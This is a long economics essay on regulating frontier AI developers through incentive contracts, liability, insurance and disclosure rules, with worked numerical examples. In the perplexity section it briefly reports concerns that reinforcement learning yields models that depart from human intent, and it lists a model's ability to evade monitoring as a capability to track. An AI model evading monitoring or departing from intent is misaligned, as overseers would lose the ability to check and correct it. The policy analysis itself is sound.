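Write F(b) for the probability that the firm is more efficient than b, and f(b) for the density at b. Suppose the regulator asks firms of about type b for slightly more effort. If the firm is one of them, each extra dollar saved is worth 1 − ψ′(e) after the cost of the effort. This is public money, so society values the gain at 1 + λ times that amount. If the firm is more efficient than b, its rent rises by ψ″(e), the rate at which the cost of the last unit of effort increases. A dollar of rent costs taxpayers 1 + λ dollars and gives the firm one dollar, for a net loss of λ. The gain and the loss balance when

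(1 + λ)[1 − ψ′(e)]f(b) = λF(b)ψ″(e),

which rearranges to

ψ′(e) = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)][F(b)/f(b)]ψ″(e).

In the example, ψ′(e) is e, ψ″(e) is 1 and F(b)/f(b) is b − 2, so the best effort is e = 1 − 0.23(b − 2). The most efficient firm makes the full effort of 1, and the least efficient makes about 0.77. The most efficient firm's rent falls from $1 million under the fixed price to about $885,000.

Baron and Myerson's regulator limits rents by distorting the prices of high-cost firms, whereas Laffont and Tirole's does so by accepting some waste. Unnecessary costs at a regulated firm therefore do not prove that its regulation is badly designed, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out. Laffont and Tirole also showed that when a firm sells to the public, the regulator can often provide incentives through the reimbursement rule alone, without using prices. This works if effort lowers the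 cost of every product in a suitably uniform way.

### A menu of cost-sharing contracts

The regulator cannot order a manager to make an effort of 0.77, because it does not see effort. Laffont and Tirole proved that the regulator can get the same result by asking the firm to announce its expected cost, then using the announcement to set the payment if the firm meets its target and the share of any overrun or saving that the firm bears. The table shows three of the contracts in the example.

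| Type b | Announced cost | Payment if the firm meets it | Firm's share of an overrun | Profit after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 2.385 | 100% | 0.885 |
| 2.5 | 1.615 | 2.420 | 88% | 0.413 |
| 3 | 2.231 | 2.527 | 77% | 0 |

The manager works until saving another dollar would take more effort than the firm's share of that dollar is worth, so a share of 77 percent produces an effort of 0.77. If the most efficient firm chose the bottom contract, it would come in $1 million under the target but keep only 77 percent of the saving, and its profit would be $769,000 instead of $885,000. If the least efficient firm chose the top contract, it would lose $115,000.

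Straight-line contracts are practical because they allow for luck. Bad weather or price rises can push an honest firm's cost above what it announced, and a contract that punished any departure from the announced cost would punish the firm for them. Under a straight-line contract, the firm pays only its share of an overrun and keeps its share of a saving. If luck averages out and neither side minds risk, the menu works as it would without luck.

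The regulator's gain from these contracts depends on how much it knows about the firm. The next table gives the social gain over a cost-plus contract for the original range of types and for a range three times as wide. The two-contract menu lets the firm choose between a fixed price and full reimbursement.

| Contract offered | b between 2 and 3 | b between 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed price | 0.50 | 0.20 |
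| Best two-contract menu | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Full menu | 0.51 | 0.30 |

A single fixed price achieves almost everything the full menu does when the range is narrow. With the wide range, the price must be high enough for a firm with a b of 5, which leaves most other firms with large profits. The two-contract menu improves on this by setting a fixed price of about $3.67 million and reimbursing the costs of firms for which that price is too low.

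William Rogerson showed in 2003 that this simple menu always captures at least three quarters of the surplus from the full menu if types are uniformly distributed and the cost of effort is quadratic, as in the example. In the wide-range example it captures 77 percent. The result answers a common objection to the theory, that no agency could calculate or explain a continuous range of contracts.

The guarantee depends on efficient firms being the ones that should make the most effort. In *Simple menus of cost-based contracts with monotone optimal effort*, An and Zhang (2018) found that the two-contract menu can do very poorly if the opposite is true and the menu motivates only some types of firm. Efficient firms then take the fixed price, while the firms with the most room for improvement choose reimbursement and make no effort. This could easily happen with AI developers, because a company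 with a mature safety team may have little left to fix, while a newcomer with a poor one may have a great deal.

### Evidence from buses, water and electricity

Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, tested the theory on French public transport. They followed 59 urban networks from 1985 to 1993, leaving out Paris, Lyon and Marseille. A single operator ran each network under a contract with the local authority, usually a fixed-price or cost-plus one. The operators knew much more than the authorities about how many buses a route needed, how much fuel a careful driver could save and what congestion cost. Operating costs averaged about twice passenger revenue, so the contracts determined who would bear large deficits.

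The operators were not choosing between these contracts, although the pair resembled Rogerson's two-contract menu. Cost-plus contracts made up nearly all arrangements in the 1970s, 60 percent in the 1980s and 25 percent in 1995, as local authorities tried to contain their deficits. Renewal was automatic until 1993, and only 1.1 percent of arrangements switched form during the study. Gagnepain and Ivaldi also found no significant difference in underlying efficiency between operators under the two contracts. This matters because, where efficient firms choose fixed prices, a comparison of costs mixes the effect of the contract with the efficiency of the firms that chose it.

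Gagnepain and Ivaldi then estimated each operator's efficiency and effort and simulated the best possible contracts. Cost-plus contracts did worse than every optimal contract they considered, including those for a regulator that cannot see the operator's type. Fixed-price contracts fell between the optimal contracts for an informed regulator and those for an uninformed one. They conjecture that fixed prices call for better-informed regulators, which fits the example, since an authority that knows roughly what a network costs can set a price that leaves the operator little rent. No French operator was ever offered the optimal menu, so the estimated gains depend on the assumption that operators would have responded to it as the model predicts.

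Other studies have the same limitation. Frank Wolak's 1994 work on Californian water utilities was a pioneering attempt to measure the effects of private information. According to Gagnepain and Ivaldi, it showed that allowing for private information can produce a different estimate of the technology than an ordinary cost function does. José Miguel Abito (2020) studied American electric utilities and used the timing of price reviews to separate effort from efficiency. The costs a utility reports at a review affect its later prices, so it has less reason to cut costs just before one.

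Telephone regulation allows a more direct comparison. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites studies in which companies under price caps, a high-power scheme, charged lower rates on average and reported higher profits than companies whose prices followed their costs. The model predicts both differences, but efficient companies may have sought out the caps, which could partly explain the results.

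In 2004 Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, went further and offered electricity distributors a real menu, which it later named the Information Quality Incentive. Each company forecast its investment spending, and Ofgem compared that forecast with one by its own consultants. The table shows three options from the first version, with the consultants' forecast set at 100.

| Company's forecast | Spending allowance | Company's share of over- or underspending | Fixed payment |
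|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 120 | 110 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 140 | 115 | 20% | −2.4 |

A company that expects to spend 100 does better by saying so. It receives 2.5 plus 40 percent of the 5 it saves on its allowance, or 4.5 in all, compared with only 0.6 if it forecasts 140. A company that needs 140 also does better by forecasting honestly, because it loses 7.4 instead of the 11.5 it would lose by forecasting 100.

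Accurate forecasting pays best only if the benchmark stays at 100 whatever the companies say, but Ofgem later built its benchmarks partly from the companies' own plans. Suppose all of them pad their forecasts by 10 percent and the benchmark rises to 110. A company that spends 100 then earns about 9 instead of 4.5, because its forecast still matches the benchmark and its allowance is higher. Companies continued to submit forecasts above Ofgem's view of efficient costs, and many later spent less than their allowances. Ofgem dropped the menu from the price controls that began in 2021 because it concluded that the menu was complicated and did too little to improve forecasts. In its place, Ofgem introduced separate rewards and penalties for the quality of business plans, and tied each company's share of savings to Ofgem's confidence in its own cost estimates.

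An AI regulator would find it even harder to get an independent benchmark, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and they supply most of the information about what good testing costs.

### When the regulator sees cost but not quality

A manager can also reduce costs by doing worse work. In the accounts, $100,000 saved by skipping inspections looks the same as $100,000 saved by better planning. Suppose the manager expects skipping inspections to cost the firm $90,000 in lost business later. Under a fixed price, the firm keeps the whole $100,000, so it skips them. If it keeps only 77 percent of savings, skipping them would gain it $77,000, which is less than the $90,000 loss, so it carries them out.

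In their 1993 book, Laffont and Tirole concluded that this argument for weaker incentives depends on whether customers can judge quality before they buy. If they can, better quality brings in more customers, so the regulator can protect quality by rewarding sales and still give the firm strong incentives to cut costs. If customers discover quality only after buying, an impatient manager can cut it without losing sales at once. The regulator then has only the cost incentive to influence both cost and quality, and must give up some savings to protect quality.

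AI safety resembles the second case, but is even harder for customers to judge. They soon find out how well a model writes code, but they may never learn whether it would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers. Even if they knew, much of the harm would fall on other people. Both first-time and repeat sales are therefore poor measures of safety.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the wider problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), where an agent divides its attention between tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others. Suppose a developer's safety team works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and does not mind how it spends them. The company asks for 20 hours of standard tests, which an agency can count, and 20 hours of open-ended searching for unexpected dangers, which it cannot, and the team does as asked. If the agency then pays even a small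 bonus for each standard test, the team earns the most by spending all 40 hours on those tests. If each kind of work is of little use without the other, the week's work loses most of its value.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a principal may do best to pay no bonus, even for a task it can measure perfectly. This holds when people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and when time spent on one task comes out of another. The principal can also give the tasks to separate teams. If one team runs the standard tests and another does the searching, a bonus for testing cannot draw hours away from searching.

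This suggests that an AI agency should share the cost of safety work instead of rewarding its results. Laffont and Tirole's regulator can do that because it sees the firm's accounts. A developer's accounts may be less informative, because the same engineers and computers often serve both safety and product development. If the government reimbursed 80 percent of safety spending, a developer would have an incentive to record product work as safety work.

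### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

In late 2026, two leading developers disagreed over a rule that raises these problems. A developer builds a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains it on tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and rewards success. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts unseen text (lower is better). Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss.

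Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from the single process of learning to predict. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's chief executive and president endorsed the idea in a post a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they did not specify in the post a first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

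Loss has advantages as a measure. It has continued to track progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). It also picks up improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, which a regulator would want to know.

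Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

One objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply, shows that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first. OpenAI's own data support this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. But pretraining has improved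 quickly since GPT-5.2, so a limit would probably restrict more of today's progress than it would have in 2024.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could change their training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. If this costs almost nothing, loss is no more useful to a regulator than an unchecked questionnaire answer, and every developer will report a figure within the limit. Comparing developers' losses is difficult even without cheating. OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each uses its own data and units.

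The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which is Holmström and Milgrom's problem in another setting. Suppose a developer needs 10 units of capability to keep up with a rival. Getting p units from pretraining costs p²/2, and getting r units from reinforcement learning costs r²/2. The cheapest plan is 5 units of each, at a cost of 25. If a limit holds pretraining to 3 units, the developer gets the other 7 from reinforcement learning and pays 29, which is 16 percent more for the same capability.

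Kaplan considers reinforcement learning riskier than pretraining because it may be more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If each unit from reinforcement learning carries twice the risk of a unit from pretraining, the limit in the example raises total risk from 15 to 17. But if reinforcement learning soon stops producing gains, the limit would work as OpenAI hopes. For example, a developer that could get at most 5 units from it would reach only 8 in total. The figures for o1 and o3 show that the gains have been large, but not how much more reinforcement learning can add.

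Kaplan proposes tracking three measures besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is the standard remedy for a neglected task and would close the most obvious gap, but it helps only if the new measures are harder to manipulate than loss. Until then, loss is more useful as a published statistic than as a legal limit, because a developer has less reason to distort a number that has no legal consequences.

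### Fryer's choice between audit and liability

In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (March 2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argues that a regulator might avoid the search for a perfect measure by letting developers choose how to be held to account. He says current laws ignore what developers know and how they will respond. He describes companies that gave up hiring algorithms because the legal risk was not worth it, even though the algorithms had chosen on merit better than people did.

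Fryer proposes two tracks for developers. On the first, a developer gives a certified auditor full access and faces lighter rules in return. On the second, it may keep its secrets but is strictly liable for harm, so it must pay even if it was not careless, and the penalties match the full cost to society. Safe developers should choose the audit because they have little to hide, while risky ones should avoid it because an auditor would expose them.

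Whether they do depends on how well auditors and courts can establish the facts. Suppose a safe developer's model will cause $5 million of harm on average and a risky developer's will cause $50 million. The audit track costs $2 million, plus a $100 million penalty if the auditor finds a serious hidden danger. The table shows each developer's expected cost in millions of dollars, with the audit track first and the liability track second.

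| Share of harm that courts charge to the developer | Chance that an audit exposes a risky developer | Safe developer: audit / liability | Risky developer: audit / liability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 2 / 5 | 62 / 50 | They separate |
| All | 25% | 2 / 5 | 27 / 50 | Both choose the audit |
| One fifth | 60% | 2 / 1 | 62 / 10 | Both choose liability |

If audits are weak, the risky developer chooses the audit track meant for safe developers and also gets lighter rules. If courts are weak, developers risk little by keeping secrets, so none volunteers for an audit. If auditors wrongly condemn a safe developer 5 percent of the time, its expected cost on the audit track rises to $7 million, and in the first row it too would choose liability.

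The third row probably comes closest to frontier AI. When someone uses a model to plan a cyberattack, investigators may never learn which model it was or whether the attacker would have managed without it. The menu is more promising for harms that leave a record, such as discrimination by a hiring system, where an auditor can compare the system's decisions about different applicants.

When harm is hard to trace, an agency can build the menu around access, which it can check directly. Suppose every new model faces a review that delays its release by a month, which costs the developer $5 million. A developer can skip the review if it lets government evaluators study the model and its test records during training. Giving this access costs any developer $3 million in staff time and exposed secrets. A developer that knows of a serious flaw also expects a 50 percent chance that the evaluators will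 find it, which would cost $20 million in repairs and lost sales.

A developer that knows of no flaw gains $2 million by granting access. One that knows of a flaw would pay $13 million on average to avoid a $5 million delay, so it chooses the review, and the agency learns where to send its best testers. The two developers choose differently as long as the evaluators would find the flaw more than one time in ten, a far lower detection rate than Fryer's auditors need in the first row of the table. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will also grant access, but the evaluators then get an early look at the model.

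## Unseen safety effort: liability, limited assets and insurance

Fryer's liability track would make a developer pay for all the harm it causes. This is attractive when effort is hidden, because a court that awards damages needs to know what harm the firm caused but not how careful it was.

Shavell (1983) models a firm's choice of care under liability in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. The *RAND Journal of Economics* published the model the next year. A firm spends x on care, after which an accident happens with probability p(x) and does harm h. The expected cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm, or x + p(x)h. A firm that must pay h after every accident faces the same expected cost, so the level of care that is cheapest for the firm is also cheapest for society. The firm stops adding care when another dollar spent on it would reduce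 expected harm by a dollar.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $5 billion and cuts the chance of a $1,000 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The precaution reduces expected harm by $9 billion, for a net gain of $4 billion. A developer that would have to pay the full $1,000 billion saves $9 billion in expected damages, so it takes the precaution even if no regulator learns of it.

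Victims must be able to prove who caused the harm. If they could do so only half the time, the precaution would save the developer $4.5 billion in expected damages, which is less than it costs, no matter how rich the developer was. The developer must also agree with society about the risk. If it believes the precaution would cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.3 percent to 0.03 percent, it expects to save only $2.7 billion. A tax on expected harm can fail for the same reason.

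Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the firm was careless, which is hard when nobody saw its precautions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would avoid this problem by making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In the bill's findings, the institute also complains that developers use contracts to pass liability to business customers who can do little to test the models.

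Sometimes the customer's precautions matter too. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study an expert, such as a doctor, who can check an AI system's advice at some cost. In their model, only liability motivates the developer to make its unseen investment in accuracy. Making the expert liable instead is better only when it gets the expert to check the advice and those checks are critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checking, the developer should be liable.

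### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Suppose the developer has $400 billion in assets. A catastrophe then costs it $400 billion instead of $1,000 billion, so the precaution's expected saving is 0.9 percent of $400 billion, or $3.6 billion. That is less than the precaution's cost of about $5 billion, so the developer skips it. The developer would need about $556 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth taking. Economists call a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause judgment-proof.

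The problem gets worse as accidents become rarer and larger. Each precaution in the table costs $5 billion and reduces expected harm by $9 billion.

| Harm | Chance without precaution | Chance with precaution | Assets needed for the firm to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% | 1% | $56 billion |
| $1,000 billion | 1% | 0.1% | $556 billion |
| $10,000 billion | 0.1% | 0.01% | $5,556 billion |

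The economist T. Randolph Beard identified a small offset in 1990. Money already spent on care can't be lost in a lawsuit, so care is slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt. In the middle row, this lowers the threshold by only about half a billion dollars.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, but was surprised to find little sign of it among major AI developers.

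The test was whether a developer could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most insurance any company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many startups would plausibly have gone bankrupt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's survival depended on whether investors would put in more money after the accident.

But $20 billion is only 2 percent of the harm in the middle row. The four large companies might still take the precaution in that row, because Trout puts their market values in the low trillions of dollars and their shareholders could lose all of that. Even at those values, none of them would take the precaution in the bottom row.

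Trout's assessment put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for a single quarter. At that rate, $20 billion is less than four months' revenue. But Anthropic still made an operating loss that quarter, so it would have to pay damages from its reserves or new investment.

The same filing lists $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and a further $150–175 billion in expected computing payments outside that total. Anthropic gets computing power and other goods in return, so these are not ordinary debts. But if a catastrophe bankrupted a developer with such contracts, its suppliers could claim compensation alongside the victims. If the developer had $400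 billion left, owed victims $1,000 billion and suppliers $250 billion, and all claims ranked equally, the victims would receive $320 billion. Anthropic looks stronger than it did on Trout's test, but the filing gives no reason to think that it could pay for a $1,000 billion catastrophe.

Trout also argues that limited assets matter less than the race for market share, founders' overconfidence and the fact that rivals benefit from a company's safety research. Firms care about future profits, and Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $80 billion in cash against accidents. If Trout is right, larger damages alone may not change developers' behaviour much either.

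### Rewarding firms for avoiding accidents

If a regulator cannot raise the fine above $400 billion, it can add a reward for every period without a catastrophe. The firm takes the $5 billion precaution only if the fine and the reward total at least $556 billion, so the reward must be about $156 billion. The regulator would almost always have to pay it, because even a careless firm avoids the catastrophe 99 percent of the time. After the cost of the precaution and the small chance of a fine, the firm keeps a rent of $150 billion.

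The regulator cannot recover this rent through an entry fee, because the fee would come out of the same $400 billion the firm needs to pay the fine. Laffont estimates that each dollar of public money costs society $1.30. At that rate, raising the money for the reward would do more than $46 billion of damage to the economy. The precaution has a net benefit of only $4 billion, so rewards are not worth using for very rare catastrophes.

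They work better for common accidents. Hiriart and Martimort (2005), in *The Benefits of Extended Liability*, study a firm with no assets that avoids an accident with probability e, at an effort cost of ψ(e). To get the firm to choose e, the regulator must pay it ψ′(e) whenever no accident happens. The firm's rent is the expected reward less the cost of effort:

R(e) = eψ′(e) − ψ(e).

The regulator then balances the harm D against the cost of care and the cost of this rent, which gives

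D = ψ′(e) + [λ/(1 + λ)]eψ″(e).

Suppose the harm is $80 million, effort costs the firm $50e² million and λ is 0.3. With full information, the regulator would have the firm avoid accidents 80 percent of the time. If effort is hidden, achieving that rate would leave the firm a rent of $32 million. The regulator does better by aiming for 65 percent, which takes a reward of $65 million for avoiding an accident and leaves a rent of $21 million.

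### Making partners and financiers liable

Another approach is to collect from a richer party connected to the firm. Under a 1980 American law on contaminated sites, the government can recover cleanup costs from a wide range of parties involved with a site, and in 1986 a court held a bank liable as a site's effective owner. Hiriart and Martimort show that the effect of extending liability in this way on safety depends on whether the firm or its partner has more bargaining power in their contract.

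Suppose the firm in the example is a contractor and a parent company sets its terms. To capture the contractor's rent, the parent pays it less when no accident happens, which weakens the safety incentive the regulator gave the contractor. If the regulator cannot control their contract, it can respond with a larger fine that falls partly on the parent. How well this works depends on how much of the parent's wealth the regulator can seize.

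| Parent's wealth at stake | Chance of avoiding an accident |
|---|---|
| $22 million or less | 47% |
| $30 million | 55% |
| $42 million or more | 65% |

Above $42 million, extra wealth makes no difference, because the regulator already does as well as it would if it controlled the contract. Several partners need more wealth in total than one would, because each tries to reduce the contractor's rent and ignores the effect on the others. Three equal partners would need about $127 million between them.

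If the firm has the bargaining power and the regulator can pay rewards, extending liability to the firm's lender adds nothing. If the regulator can only impose fines, extending liability can make accidents more likely, as Pitchford found in 1995. Suppose the firm earns $50 million from a project and pays a $50 million fine after an accident. It then avoids accidents half the time. If the fine rises to $55 million, the lender must pay the last $5 million. A lender in a competitive market breaks even, so it charges about $6.5 million more when there is no accident. The firm then keeps only $43.5 million if it avoids an accident, and its chance of avoiding one falls to 43.5 percent.

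A cloud provider that an AI developer cannot do without resembles the parent, so making the provider liable might improve safety. Making lenders liable is riskier if they are competing to fund a startup.

Benjamin Gil Friedman instead proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). In the $1,000 billion example, rivals would owe the remaining $600 billion. The developer that caused the harm would still lose only $400 billion, so its own incentive to take the precaution would not change. But the precaution would save its rivals $5.4 billion in expected payments, so they would gain even if they paid its full $5 billion cost. They would first have to check that the developer had taken it, which is difficult when companies guard their secrets.

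### When insurers monitor and when they only spread losses

Insurers routinely assess other companies' risks. Suppose the law required the developer to insure the whole $1,000 billion and the insurer could see whether the developer had taken the precaution. The fair premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it, so the developer would take the precaution. An insurer that could not see whether the developer had taken it would charge $10 billion either way. The developer would have even less reason to be careful than without insurance, because the insurer would pay the damages. The law has to make insurance compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy cover for damages it would never pay.

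Trout finds that insurers monitor best when they have a few large clients and could lose a great deal from a single accident, because they cannot wait for data to accumulate. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on its findings. Mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, also have a good record, because the owners benefit directly from fewer accidents.

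Insurers do much less to reduce risk when they sell many small policies, or when a rival can win over a client whose risk they have just paid to reduce. Some reduce lawsuits instead of harm. Researchers found that cyber insurers helped clients hire lawyers who hid damaging information. Trout argues that strict liability makes this less worthwhile, because hiding evidence of carelessness no longer helps the client. Flat-fee compensation funds, such as the American oil spill fund, spread losses without rewarding care.

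Existing insurance policies exclude most AI catastrophes. Trout proposes requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. The developers could form a mutual insurer together, but they could not use insurers they own individually. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

The precaution in the example would reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $18 million with $2 billion of cover, and by $180 million with $20 billion. In either case, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand a $5 billion precaution or offer a discount large enough to pay for it. Compulsory insurance could still lead to cheaper precautions, shared safety research and regular inspections.

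More liability can also make insurance more expensive. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for businesses could therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect.

### Larger damages for smaller accidents

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punishing developers for accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose one near miss in ten turns into the $1,000 billion catastrophe, and the precaution cuts the chance of a near miss from 10 percent to 1 percent. A court could charge $100 billion for each near miss, whether or not a catastrophe followed. The precaution would then save the developer $9 billion in expected damages, the same as under full liability, and a firm with $400 billion could pay the charge. The court would have to estimate how close the accident came to catastrophe, and the developer would have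 a strong reason to hide near misses.

Chen and Hua (2024) reach a related result in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* for products such as self-driving vehicles, which may cause both ordinary accidents and harm too large for full liability to be practical. They find that making firms pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy. A well-designed liability rule can also lead firms to do the right amount of research on reducing AI's general risk.

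However, liability cannot achieve full efficiency when research specifically targets extreme risk. In the near-miss example, a safeguard that stops near misses from becoming catastrophes, but does not prevent the near misses themselves, would not reduce the damages the developer pays for near misses. In the later *Economic Journal* version, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting extreme risk can do better than liability.

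### Safety rules alongside liability

Rules avoid the problem of limited assets, because a firm must meet them before it operates. But a regulator that cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all. Shavell compares rules with liability in an example where firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each firm knows its own figure, while the regulator knows only the range. Ideally, the least dangerous firm would spend about $69 on care and the most dangerous about $92. If the regulator relies on a standard alone, it should require every firm to spend $86.12.

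| Firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Most dangerous firm's care under liability alone | Better policy if used alone | Best standard if used with liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $89 | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $84 | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $80 | Standard | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, the best policy combines liability with a standard. The regulator can set a lower standard because dangerous firms will exceed it to avoid paying damages, which spares safer firms unnecessary expense. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so adding it changes nothing.

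The combination works only if firms that meet the standard remain liable. If meeting the $70 standard protected them from lawsuits, as a safe harbour would, the most dangerous firm in the first row would cut its care from $89 to $70.

The last row probably fits catastrophic AI risks best, since harm may be hard to trace and far larger than a developer's assets. This supports legal scholar Ramakrishnan's (2026) conclusion that government institutions or neutral experts urgently need the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. Liability can provide more of the incentive for safety when harms are smaller and easier to trace, such as when a coding agent damages a customer's systems.

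Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that firms don't know. Suppose all firms have $80,000 in assets, victims sue 90 percent of the time, and firms expect a shared hazard to add $10,000 to the harm. If the regulator knows the hazard will add $20,000, the best standard alongside liability rises from $70 to $81. If the regulator knows the hazard will add nothing, it should set no standard, because liability already makes firms careful enough. An AI agency could be in this position if intelligence services told it about planned attacks that developers didn't know about.

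## Voluntary disclosure: when silence gives a firm away and when it does not

Standards and liability both work better when the agency knows how dangerous each firm is. A developer with good safety results has a reason to share them, and the agency may also learn something from other developers' silence. Disclosure works this way only for hard information, which a firm can withhold but not fake, such as a test result that outsiders can reproduce. Cheap talk is a statement that anyone can make and nobody can check, such as a lobbyist's forecast of lost jobs.

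Suppose five developers, each with a different safety grade from 1 to 5, sell models to hospitals. A hospital pays $1 million for each grade it expects a model to have. If no developer shows its grade, hospitals expect the average of 3 and pay everyone $3 million. The developers with grades 4 and 5 can then earn more by showing theirs. That leaves grades 1 to 3, which average 2, so the grade-3 developer shows its grade too. The remaining two average 1.5, so the grade-2 developer does the same. Only the grade-1 developer stays silent, and hospitals can infer its grade from its silence.

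Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that buyers can reach its end result in one step. If a seller says a box holds "at least six" apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

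To prove this in general, suppose two sellers with products of different quality made the same statement and received the same price. Buyers would pay something between the values of the two products, so the better seller would earn more by revealing its exact quality. In equilibrium, therefore, sellers with products of different quality never make the same statement. By this argument, a law against lying makes a law that compels disclosure unnecessary.

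Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, and gave a regulated firm addressing its regulator as an example. The result shows how an agency can avoid the problem with unchecked questionnaires. If developers hold hard evidence and the agency is willing to treat silence as the worst possible news, it can assign the heaviest testing to any developer that discloses nothing. Each developer except the most dangerous then gains by showing its results, and the agency doesn't have to pay it to do so.

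### When the firm may have nothing to show

Unravelling also requires the audience to know that the firm has results. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when publishing it would not reduce the company's future earnings. His explanation was that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one.

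Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only half of developers have tested their models. If customers treated every silent developer as average, at 0.5, developers with results below 0.5 would stay silent. The silent group would then consist of all the untested developers, who average 0.5, and the tested ones below 0.5, who average 0.25. The group's average would be 0.417, so developers with results between 0.417 and 0.5 would now disclose. That would lower the average slightly further, and the process would stop at about 0.414.

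To find the stopping point for any share r of developers with results, call it t. A developer with a result of exactly t gains nothing from disclosing, so t must equal the average safety of the silent group:

t = [(1 − r)/2 + rt²/2] / [(1 − r) + rt].

The solution is t = √(1 − r) / [1 + √(1 − r)].

| Developers with results | Those below this level stay silent | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding results |
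|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, customers think worse of developers that stay silent, so fewer developers with results withhold them. But even when 99 percent of developers have results, the worst 9 percent of those can still withhold them, because customers can't tell these developers from the few that have none. Customers therefore treat developers without results as less safe than they are on average.

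An agency could remove much of the doubt about whether a silent developer has results to withhold by requiring developers to state which tests they have run, even if it let them keep the results private. If a developer disclosed a test but withheld the result, Grossman's model would apply, and the agency could infer that the result was bad.

Outside news can also expose a firm that has been withholding a result. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model to investors who learn bad news independently. Suppose half of developers have results and an outside researcher proves that one model's safety is below 0.4. If its developer stays silent, outsiders now estimate the model's safety at 0.17 instead of 0.41. A developer with a result of 0.3 will therefore publish it to raise that estimate, and the timing suggests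 that it had the result all along.

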